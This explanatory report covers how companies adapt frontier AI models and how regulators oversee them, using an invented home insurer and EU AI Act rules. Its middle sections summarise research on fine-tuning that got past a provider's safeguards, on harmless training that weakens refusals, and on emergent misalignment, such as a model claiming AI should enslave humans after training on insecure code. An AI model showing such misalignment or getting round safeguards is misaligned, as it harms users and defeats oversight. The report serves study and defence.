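# Overseeing the companies that adapt and deploy frontier AI models

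## Which companies adapt frontier AI models, and why are they hard to oversee?

General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, are trained on very broad data, and people can adapt them to many tasks. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models, and training one costs so much that only a few companies attempt it. Most organisations that use a frontier model therefore did not build it. They give it instructions, connect it to their own records and software, sometimes train it a little further, and offer the result to staff or customers under their own name.

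An upstream developer trains the original model, and a downstream company adapts or deploys someone else's model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses a narrower term, "downstream developer", for anyone who modifies a model that another party built, which excludes those who use a model unmodified. This distinction is hard to draw in practice, because the paper's examples of modification include careful wording of the instructions, and almost any serious business use involves some of that. Downstream developers range from individuals and academic researchers to multinational corporations, and a few intend harm. They exist because upstream developers lack the capacity and sector knowledge to adapt a model to every hospital, bank and law firm.

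An oversight body, such as a regulator or public auditor, has to find out what these companies are doing with the models, which is difficult. Pellworth Mutual, an invented example, sells home insurance in an EU country. It fine-tunes a frontier model on its past claims so that the system can read a new claim, compare it with the policy and propose a sum. A human claims handler then approves or corrects the sum. A year later, Pellworth lets the system pay claims below €2,000 without a handler.

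### The supply chain

Pellworth usually gets the upstream developer's model through an intermediary. This may be a cloud host, such as Microsoft Azure or Amazon Bedrock, which runs models on its own machines and rents out their use, or a model hub, a website from which anyone can download models. Hugging Face is the main hub. The users, further along the chain, are Pellworth's claims handlers and the policyholders whose claims the system assesses.

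| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream developer | How it trained and tested the model; how customers use it, if they connect to the developer's own servers | The model, the safeguards around it, and who may use its service |
| Cloud host | Use of the models it runs for customers | Which models it offers, and on what terms |
| Model hub | Uploads, downloads, and the parent model that an uploader declares | What it lists or removes |
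| Downstream company | Its own instructions, records and software, and what happens to its customers | All of those, and the model's internals if its access allows |
| User | The answer or decision in their own case | What they type or submit |

Real chains are more complicated than the table shows. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop with GitHub, describes a nonlinear chain in which some steps repeat, others run in parallel, and fine-tuning may never happen. One company can also hold several positions. OpenAI trains models, sells access to them and runs a store for applications that other people build on them. This gives one company more of the responsibility, but it leaves outsiders fewer points at which to examine the chain.

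Chains can also be longer than they appear. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traced the download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face up to August 2025. Drawing on that research, Hugging Face (2026) reported that models from independent or unaffiliated developers made up 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, while industry's share fell from around 70% to 37%. Many of these independents compress, adapt and redistribute models that larger organisations trained. A company that downloads a well-known model may therefore be using a copy that an independent developer has modified.

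### Four ways to adapt a model

Prompting is the lightest form of adaptation because it leaves the model itself unchanged. Pellworth writes an instruction that the model receives before each claim, telling it, for instance, to assess the claim against the policy and cite the clause that applies. An employee can rewrite the instruction in an afternoon, and the change may alter thousands of decisions without anyone outside the company knowing.

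A company can also connect the model to data. When a claim arrives, a program searches Pellworth's records for the policy, the photographs and any earlier claims, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. The output then depends on those records as well as the model. If the database holds an outdated policy, the system will assess the claim against the wrong terms.

Scaffolding is software around the model that gives it tools, memory or several steps of work. At Pellworth, one step extracts the facts from the claim, another compares them with the policy, and a third checks the repair estimate against current prices. Some scaffolds have the model produce several candidate answers and keep the one that a second model rates highest. The scaffold also determines when a human sees the file. To move from assessing claims to paying them, Pellworth's engineers change the scaffold by connecting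 the system to the payments software and removing an approval step. The model stays the same, so an overseer who asked only about changes to the model would miss the most consequential change Pellworth makes.

Fine-tuning alters a model by training it further on a smaller dataset, which adjusts its weights, the very large set of internal numbers its behaviour depends on. Pellworth assembles past claims, each paired with the decision a handler reached. The training procedure compares the model's output with the recorded decision, shifts the weights slightly to make that decision more likely, and repeats this across the whole set. The fine-tuned model then settles claims much as Pellworth's handlers used to, including their bad habits. The process can also weaken the developer's safeguards, even when nobody intends it. Williams and colleagues cite research that put the typical cost of fine-tuning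 below 1% of the cost of the original training, which helps explain why so many people do it.

### Three kinds of access

A company's type of access to a model determines which of these adaptations it can make and who else can observe them. Most business use goes through an application programming interface (API). The company's software sends text to servers run by the developer or a cloud host, and receives text back. The weights stay on those servers. With API access, Pellworth could write prompts, connect data and build scaffolding, and the server operator could monitor the traffic and cut off a customer who broke the rules.

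Hosted fine-tuning, which Pellworth buys, goes a step further. The company uploads its training examples, the host runs the training, and the tuned model stays on the host's machines. The host can inspect the examples, but this check can fail. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 act on harmful instructions, getting past both the dataset inspection and the automatic filters on inputs and outputs.

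In the third arrangement, the company has the model's weights. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware and alter it as they please, including its safeguards. Partnership on AI notes that many such models run on relatively inexpensive machines, where misuse may escape direct monitoring.

Holding a model's weights has a safety advantage, because the company can examine its modified model closely. Williams and colleagues think such a company may therefore be better placed to find and fix problems than one that has tuned a model through an interface. Pellworth, for example, cannot look inside the model its claims department depends on. However, the developer can monitor use through its interface, and it loses that ability when the downstream company holds the weights.

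The market seems to be moving towards open models. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), many businesses are turning to less sophisticated models to contain costs, including open ones, particularly from China. Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom* reported in October 2026 that Microsoft's revenue from open-source models on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, had risen tenfold in a year. When a business rents an open model from a host instead of running it on its own hardware, the host can still observe how the model is used. The developer no longer can, and it may be in a country beyond the overseer's reach.

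### How many there are

Nobody appears to have a good count of downstream companies. The available figures measure related things, and the older ones are out of date. In early 2025, Williams and colleagues cited over 900,000 models on Hugging Face and more than 18,000 organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in late 2023, up from about 1,000 early that year.

The Hugging Face number has since more than tripled. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the hub's own mid-year report, gives 2.96 million public models in August 2026. Many are derived from a few model families. The mid-year report, as quoted by Constellation Research, attributes 151,448 derivatives to Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and 82,506 to Google's models. It also says that 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appear each day. The totals depend on what counts as a derivative.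 In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 for Qwen, or over 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen.

The hub's total is far too high as a count of companies adapting frontier models, because it includes hobby projects, abandoned experiments and copies converted to another file format. Qwen models alone account for 28,531 conversions to one popular format. According to The AI Wire, 85.6% of the models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and models with more than 100 billion weights, the size range where one would expect to find frontier systems, account for about 1% of all downloads. The total also misses adaptation done through interfaces or on private servers, so it would not include Pellworth. Other studies of open models provide little independent check on these numbers because they tend to use the same source. *The ATOM Report* (2026) takes its primary data from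 Hugging Face, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* maps the family trees of 1.86 million models there.

The hub's family trees link each derivative to its parent, and a filter that Hugging Face (2026) added in May 2026 lets visitors separate original models from fine-tuned, merged and compressed ones. Closed models have no public equivalent, so the best evidence is what their sellers disclose about customers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its models reached more than two million businesses, but that figure must include many firms whose staff simply use ChatGPT. Anthropic's disclosure, in a prospectus it filed for a share sale in October 2026, is narrower and more useful. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports from the filing that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. About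 250 of them had brought in $10 million or more. Existing customers are also spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, according to the calculation in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

There is no direct update to the figure of 18,000 for Microsoft. RCRTech's *Cloud and AI drive strong quarter for Microsoft* (2025) describes Foundry as a place where customers design, customise and manage AI applications, which is close to a definition of downstream work. But the Microsoft results that Mint reported in October 2026 give only growth rates, including a fivefold rise in customers building with several models, and no total.

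Well over ten thousand businesses probably spend heavily on another company's frontier model, since one developer alone has that many large accounts. These figures don't show how many of them fine-tune the model or build scaffolding around it, and how many just buy a coding assistant for their engineers. Spending is also a poor guide to risk. Pellworth might pay its host less than $100,000 a year and still decide most of the claims in a small town.

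### What each party knows

The public relies on an oversight body to check Pellworth. The oversight body relies largely on what Pellworth reports, and Pellworth relies on what the upstream developer has disclosed about the model. At each link in this chain of delegation, one party depends on work it cannot watch. Economists call this information asymmetry, which means that one side knows things relevant to the other's decisions and may have reasons to withhold them.

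The developer has the model's training data, the results of its own internal tests and a record of past failures, but it knows little about household insurance in one EU country. Williams and colleagues think it unlikely that any developer could foresee the risks of every modification its customers might make. Pellworth knows about the claims, the policyholders, the complaints and the pressure on the claims department to save money, but it has only partial knowledge of how the model came to behave as it does. The overseer has no first-hand knowledge of the model or of how Pellworth uses it.

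Suppose Pellworth's handlers used to pay less on claims from one district because a local firm did cheap repairs, but the firm has since closed. The fine-tuned model has learned the old discount from those settlements, so policyholders in the district now receive too little. A developer or host inspecting the training examples would find ordinary claims with plausible payments. A policyholder sees only one letter, and the insurance supervisor sees only annual totals, which hide the district's low payments. Only Pellworth has the records that would reveal the error, and someone there would have to compare payments with repair costs in each district to find it. Underpayment doesn't hurt Pellworth's accounts, so its staff are in no hurry to check.

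Pellworth also lacks information about the developer's work. If the developer retires the version that Pellworth tuned, Pellworth has to repeat the fine-tuning on its successor, and may find that the system refuses slightly more claims than before. Pellworth can measure the change, but explaining it would require Pellworth to know what the developer altered and the developer to know what Pellworth counts as a valid claim. Partnership on AI warns that responsibilities can be neglected in chains like this, and that thin documentation for downstream developers makes the problem worse.

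An insurer is in some respects easy to oversee. Its financial supervisor can already demand records, and European data-protection law applies to any personal data in its training examples. But the supervisor has trouble knowing which records to demand and how to recognise a bad answer. A start-up that sells a modified model to other businesses may have no sectoral supervisor.

It is hard to judge how serious the problem is from the record of harm. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of downstream developers causing concrete harm "surprisingly scarce". They suspect this is partly because harm is difficult to trace to a particular modification, and they add that journalists mostly cover the misuse of AI systems and seldom ask whether anyone had altered the underlying model. An overseer who has only the list of known incidents cannot tell whether harm from adaptation is rare or is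 going unrecorded, as Pellworth's underpayments would be.

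## How much can adaptation change a model's risks?

Upstream developers test their models before release. They ask the model for help with fraud, poisons or hacking, count how often it refuses, and measure how well it performs dangerous tasks. The results come from one set of weights running with particular settings and tools. Pellworth, the invented insurer, runs different weights with different tools, so its supplier's results may not hold for Pellworth's version.

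Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Training on a narrow task sometimes changes how a model behaves on unrelated ones. Fine-tuning, tools and scaffolding can also make a model good at tasks it did badly when the developer tested it.

### Weaker refusals after harmless training

A model fresh from its main training will answer harmful requests along with harmless ones. Developers train it further, on example answers and human ratings, until it declines most of the harmful ones. Fine-tuning then moves the same weights for a different purpose. It searches for the change in weights, Δθ, that minimises

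−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the original weights, and each training example i consists of a standing instruction sᵢ, a user's message uᵢ and the desired answer aᵢ. The sum is smallest when the model gives the desired answers the highest probability. It doesn't depend on how the model handles requests that aren't in the training set. Pellworth's past claims contain no requests for help with fraud, so the model's tendency to refuse such requests can change without affecting the sum.

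Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured this drift in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open model from Meta, for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, covering 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Another harmless dataset produced slightly smaller rises. Fraud and economic harm were among the categories where safety consistently worsened most. Someone trying to remove a model's safeguards can do so even more thoroughly, at little cost.

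Those models are long out of date, but newer ones show the same weakness. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, produced 150 fine-tuned versions of two small open models for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They trained each version on about 14,600 harmless question-and-answer pairs and tested it with 440 unsafe requests. Compliance with those requests rose substantially in every case where people had written the training answers. When one of the models trained on its own answers to the same questions, it lost far less of its safety, so the unfamiliar content of the data probably does more damage than the training process itself.

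Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the data isn't conversational. According to *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on school maths problems made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct less safe, though openly harmful data did more damage. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that models which process speech and sound also refuse less often after harmless fine-tuning, even though they still detect that a request is harmful. Refusal seems to depend on a partly separate mechanism, which training can disable without removing the model's ability to recognise harmful requests.

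Medical models give the best evidence about products that people might deploy. *SafeTune* (2026) builds a clinical assistant from 8,000 patient consultations. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) uses multi-turn conversations in Japanese to compare medical models with the general models they came from. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests published models on 1,100 risky medical questions, with GPT-5 as the judge.

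| General model | Medical version | Measure | General | Medical | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Clinical assistant | Harmful requests refused | 87.0% | 57.5% | *SafeTune* |
| Qwen3-8B | II-Medical-8B | Safety score (higher is safer) | 5.60 | 4.50 | *JMedEthicBench* |
| Qwen3-32B | II-Medical-32B-Preview | Safety score (higher is safer) | 6.40 | 4.85 | *JMedEthicBench* |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraMedical | Unsafe answers | 1.6% | 61.2% | Li and colleagues |
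| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Another medical fine-tune | Unsafe answers | 1.6% | 4.8% | Li and colleagues |

The clinical assistant's score on a medical exam fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a clinic that tested only medical accuracy would have missed the change. The larger Qwen model lost more than the smaller one, which gives little reason to expect that scale will solve the problem.

The last two rows are harder to interpret. Two medical versions of one model differ by more than fifty percentage points, so the loss must depend heavily on the data and the training method. It may also depend on the test. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than its general counterpart, while three other medical families were less safe. The two papers may have used different versions of UltraMedical,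 and controlling a robot is a different task from answering questions about poisons. Still, a buyer who read only one paper would think the matter more settled than it is.

Refusals are only part of safety. Most of Pellworth's errors will involve ordinary claims that the system should process but may process badly. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a medically fine-tuned version on tests closer to that problem, including handling contradictions, keeping priorities stable and treating demographic groups alike. The fine-tuned version did worse on every safety measure, and the training appeared to amplify demographic bias. The study covers only one pair of models, but an insurer that trains a model on past decisions has good reason to run a similar comparison.

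### How well the fixes work

Adding refusals to the training data can partly reverse the loss of safety from fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues mixed harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, into Alpaca and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo again. With 500 such examples, the rate of worst-grade answers fell from 31.8% to 19.7%. Doubling the number to 1,000 brought no further improvement, and the rate stayed far above the original model's 5.5%.

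Later methods work on the weights. *RefusalGuard* constrains fine-tuning to preserve the internal structure on which refusals depend. In tests, this kept much more of the model's safety, with competitive results in maths. Other methods repair the model after fine-tuning. In the *SafeTune* experiments, one repair raised the clinical assistant's refusals from 57.5% to 72.0% with almost no loss of medical accuracy. At full strength, the same kind of repair cut refusals to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%, so a company that applies one has to retest the model. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found that further training on benign data restored only part of the safety a model had lost.

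The upstream developer's choices also matter. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that safeguards last longer when the developer's safety data is less similar to the later fine-tuning data. Pellworth has never seen its supplier's safety data, so it cannot use this finding to predict how long the safeguards will last.

The most encouraging result for Pellworth comes from hosted fine-tuning, the kind it buys. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the model became less likely to comply with unsafe requests. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during training or when the model answers. In 2023, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through the same company's service had made it much less safe, so a supplier's controls may be able to reverse the usual effect. Outsiders cannot tell which control caused the improvement, or whether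 it is still in place.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then began to claim, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means going against what people intend or value.

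According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original researchers chose those eight questions after the fact because the answers were interesting, and that on 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate of misaligned answers was 6%.

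*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control from the original work in which the same flawed code was presented as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code was nearly identical, so the model must have been responding to the intention that the examples implied. The same paper identifies a pattern of internal activity that exists before fine-tuning and seems to produce the misalignment. Suppressing the pattern throughout training cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without this fine-tuning produced rates of up to 45.4%. Other researchers attribute the misalignment to the training process itself. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reviews the rival explanations and concludes that the question remains open, partly because the experiments differ too much to test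 one explanation against another.

To test how common the effect is, Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each on secure code. The models then completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about how the speaker would treat a friend who betrayed them. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the friend down with a gun. But only two of the 12 models differed significantly from their secure-code copies in both training runs, and three more did in one. The experiment also reproduced the effect in GPT-4o.

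In most affected models, the misalignment appeared only after the model had learned nearly all of the task. Stopping training early avoided it in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. The researchers could not obtain intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but training it with a much lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step) removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

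This makes emergent misalignment look manageable, though there were only two runs per model and the two AI judges agreed only moderately on a sample of the answers. But susceptibility rose with size, and both of the consistently affected models had more than 200 billion weights. A small open model may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when a company like Pellworth tunes a large one.

The effect does not require code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes follow-up work in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports all produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Affected models may still refuse direct requests for harm, so a company that tests only refusals could pass a model that behaves badly in open conversation.

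Reading the training data may not reveal the problem either. Companies often fine-tune on examples that another model wrote. In one experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed every number with a sinister association, such as 666. Training a model on the remaining numbers, which would look harmless to a person inspecting them, could still cause misalignment.

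Some of Pellworth's settlements underpay policyholders in one district, which could teach a model something bad. These are a minority among thousands of fair decisions, whereas the code in Betley's experiment was deliberately insecure. Training on ordinary claims data therefore seems unlikely to cause broad misalignment, but asking the model a set of open-ended questions would be an easy way to check.

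### Greater capability

Companies adapt models to make them more useful, but some of the added ability can also do harm. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and enhanced with a gain of 5 would perform as well as an unenhanced model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

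According to a summary by Williams and colleagues, most of the enhancements that Davidson's group studied improved performance on the relevant benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase would have. The enhancements included teaching a model to use a search engine, prompting it to reason step by step, having it choose among several candidate answers, and training it on better data. They all cost far less than training a larger model, which is a problem for rules such as the EU's that use training compute to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

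Each multiple applies to a particular benchmark, so a twentyfold gain in arithmetic does not give a model the general ability of one trained with twenty times the compute. The multiples also date from 2023, and developers have since built some of these techniques, especially step-by-step reasoning, into their models. A downstream company can hardly gain the same improvement again, but it can still add private data, specialised tools and access to other systems. If a developer finds that its model cannot carry out a dangerous task, that finding therefore covers only the tools and prompts the developer tried. Williams and colleagues add that even a less advanced model could become unacceptably risky if someone enhanced it enough.

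Capability and weakened refusals can also compound each other. Li and colleagues found concrete, usable instructions for harm in 1.5% of the general Llama model's answers and 47.5% of UltraMedical's. They suspect that medical training makes unsafe answers more specific and confident as well as more frequent.

### Harm outside the laboratory

Laboratory evidence that adaptation can weaken a model's refusals has accumulated much faster than documented cases of harm. In early 2025, Williams and colleagues' closest example was the image generator Stable Diffusion, which people had modified to produce more realistic deepfakes. They thought some deepfakes in the news had plausibly come from modified models, but they could not show this for any particular image.

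Later writing has not removed the difficulty. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg refer to an increasing number of reported AI failures, but these concern foundation models in general. For modified models, they work through scenarios. In one, a fine-tuned model falsely accuses a law professor of a crime, and they assume for the sake of argument that news reports in the tuning data caused the error. In another, a chatbot that judges eligibility for car insurance learns to discriminate from the company's old decisions. Both scenarios are believable, but neither is a documented case of harm from fine-tuning. To show that fine-tuning caused a harm, an investigator would need to run the original and adapted models on the same input, and companies seldom publish what is needed to do this.

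### What a downstream company should retest

Hacker and Holweg propose that the upstream developer test the original model on standard benchmarks and document the results, and that the company adapting it test the adapted version in the setting where people will use it. They also recommend keeping the original available, so that anyone investigating a bad output can find out whether the adaptation caused it. Pellworth does not hold the weights, so it should run its tests on the original and save the answers while the supplier still offers that version.

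Pellworth should first repeat a standard refusal test on both versions. It should then test them with requests from its own business, such as an employee asking for a plausible but false reason to reject a claim. It should also give both versions copies of the same claims that differ only in irrelevant details, including the claimant's name and district, and compare the sums they propose. Some claims should contain contradictions or lack documents. A short set of open-ended questions unrelated to insurance would help detect emergent misalignment. Pellworth should also check that the model still handles legitimate claims, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a refusal test.

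One run of each test is too few. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues found, two versions made with the same model, data and settings, but different random seeds, complied with 73% and 82% of unsafe requests. Even a single version can refuse a request once and comply the next time. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns that absolute rates from different evaluators are not interchangeable, so Pellworth should use the same judge for both versions and have people check a sample of its verdicts.

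New weights are a reason to test again, whether they come from Pellworth's own fine-tuning or a supplier's update. According to the same paper, safety can also change when a company runs unchanged weights in a different mode, for example by switching on the model's step-by-step "thinking". The scaffold needs its own tests, with the real tools connected to dummy accounts. An error rate that was tolerable while a handler checked every payment may be far too high once Pellworth lets the system pay small claims by itself.

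## Who is legally responsible for an adapted model?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It assigns duties by role. A provider develops a model or system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. One company can hold both roles, and it can take on a new role by adapting what it bought.

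The Act also distinguishes models from systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds the components people need to use it, such as an interface. Pellworth's supplier provides a model. Pellworth provides a system because it combines that model with claims records and payments software. It is also the deployer because its own handlers use the system. The heaviest duties fall on providers of general-purpose models and providers of high-risk systems, and Pellworth is currently neither.

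### What the developer must tell its customers

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list four basic duties that Article 53 places on model providers. A provider must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, which the authorities can request. It must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

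Pellworth benefits mainly from the second duty, which should give it enough information about the model to build a system and meet its own obligations. But the supplier only has to describe the model it sells, so it can comply fully without knowing how often Pellworth's fine-tuned version refuses a harmful request or misreads a policy.

A developer doesn't have to provide the two kinds of documentation if it publishes the model's weights, architecture and information on use under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model freely. The Commission reasons that this openness already provides transparency. That may be true for a research laboratory, but a small insurer cannot learn much about a model's failures by looking at its weights.

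The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against cyberattack and report serious incidents.

### When a company becomes a high-risk provider

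The Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It also treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in regulated products. Home insurance is in neither group. Hacker and Holweg also describe housing and car insurance as outside the high-risk category, although discrimination there can do serious harm.

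Under Article 25, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system in three ways. It can put its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market. It can substantially modify such a system, which means making a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Or it can take a system that wasn't high-risk, such as a general-purpose chatbot, and use it for a high-risk purpose. Hacker and Holweg argue that an employer whose personnel department runs a few job applicants through ChatGPT immediately becomes a high-risk provider, even if someone checks the results by hand.

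Suppose Pellworth starts selling health insurance and uses its system to assess applicants and set their premiums. Even if the weights haven't changed, Pellworth now has to manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, design for human oversight, and assess whether the system conforms to the rules before using it.

Pellworth's system would probably still be high-risk if a person made the final decision, because it proposes a sum. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes draft guidelines that the Commission issued in May 2026. Under the draft, a system that only refers a human to relevant data may fall outside the high-risk category because it performs a preparatory task, but one that gives a specific recommendation plays a "decisive role" and remains in the category.

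When a company takes over as the provider of a high-risk system, the original provider loses that role but must still help the new one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that the original provider must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. Failure to do so can now bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

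However, the duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers also have another reason to exclude high-risk uses, because under the draft guidelines a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable without excluding them will be taken to intend them. Many providers of general-purpose systems will presumably exclude these uses. A customer that ignores the exclusion could then have all the duties of a high-risk provider but no right under this provision to the documents it needs.

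Pellworth would be in a somewhat better position, because it buys a model and builds the system itself. A separate paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including model suppliers, to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get. This paragraph has no exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk use. It does exempt some free and open-source components, but not general-purpose models.

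### What deployers must do

Article 26 requires companies that use a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign competent people to oversee it. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months and tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them. Public bodies and some private deployers, including those that use AI to price life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using a high-risk system.

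Very little of this applies to Pellworth's home-insurance claims. For systems outside the high-risk category, Hacker and Holweg find only baseline duties, such as telling people when they are dealing with an AI system and making sure staff understand AI. The EU weakened the staff duty in 2026, and companies now have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

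Pellworth therefore takes on no significant new duty under the AI Act when it removes the handler from claims below €2,000. It must still comply with data-protection law, insurance regulation and the terms of the policy. But an AI authority that looked only for high-risk systems would have no reason to inspect it.

| What the company does | Its role | Main duties under the AI Act | Main supervisor |
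|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a general-purpose model and sells access | Model provider | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary; safety duties if the model has systemic risk | AI Office |
| Builds a home-insurance claims system on someone else's model | Provider and deployer of an ordinary system | Transparency in some cases, AI literacy | National authority |
| Uses that system to price health insurance | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system | Risk management, testing, documentation, assessment before use | National financial supervisor |
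| Uses another company's high-risk recruitment system as instructed | Deployer | Human oversight, monitoring, logs, notice to applicants | National authority |
| Modifies a model with more than a third of its original training compute | Probably a model provider | Model-provider duties, mostly limited to the modification | AI Office |

### The postponed dates

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them because the technical standards and many of the national enforcement authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and health-insurance pricing, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products.

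The high-risk duties do not apply to systems already in service on the relevant date until someone significantly changes their design. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private company that launches a recruitment system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore avoid the duties indefinitely. It might then hesitate to replace an outdated model, even with a safer one, because the change could trigger those duties. The amendment does not settle whether routine fine-tuning counts as a significant change.

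### The one-third threshold

The Act is least clear about a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model for an ordinary purpose. Article 25 covers high-risk systems, not models. The only guidance is in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. The recital limits a provider's duties after fine-tuning to the modification but doesn't specify who that provider is.

Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that the recital could refer only to the original developer. They think the recital more likely covers anyone who modifies the model, since the original developer may not know about the modification. In their example, an organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If only the original developer could be a provider, nobody would have to assess the resulting model.

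The Commission also includes downstream modifiers, but only when they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. A common approximation for training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it processes. The factor of six arises because each token requires roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to calculate the correction. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives

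6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The threshold is a third of that, or 1.2 × 10²⁵. If Pellworth fine-tunes the model on one billion tokens, it uses

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹ = 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

Pellworth has reached about one five-thousandth of the threshold. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, the test for this kind of fine-tuning only compares token counts. To become a model provider, Pellworth would need more than five trillion tokens, which is over a billion claims at 5,000 tokens per claim. Its existing data covers 200,000 claims.

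Developers often keep the compute figure secret. If a modifier cannot be expected to know it and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other general-purpose models. In the example, the substitute is 3.6 times lower than the true threshold, so a modifier can face a stricter test just because its supplier does not disclose its compute. Pellworth is unaffected because it is still about 1,400 times below the substitute threshold.

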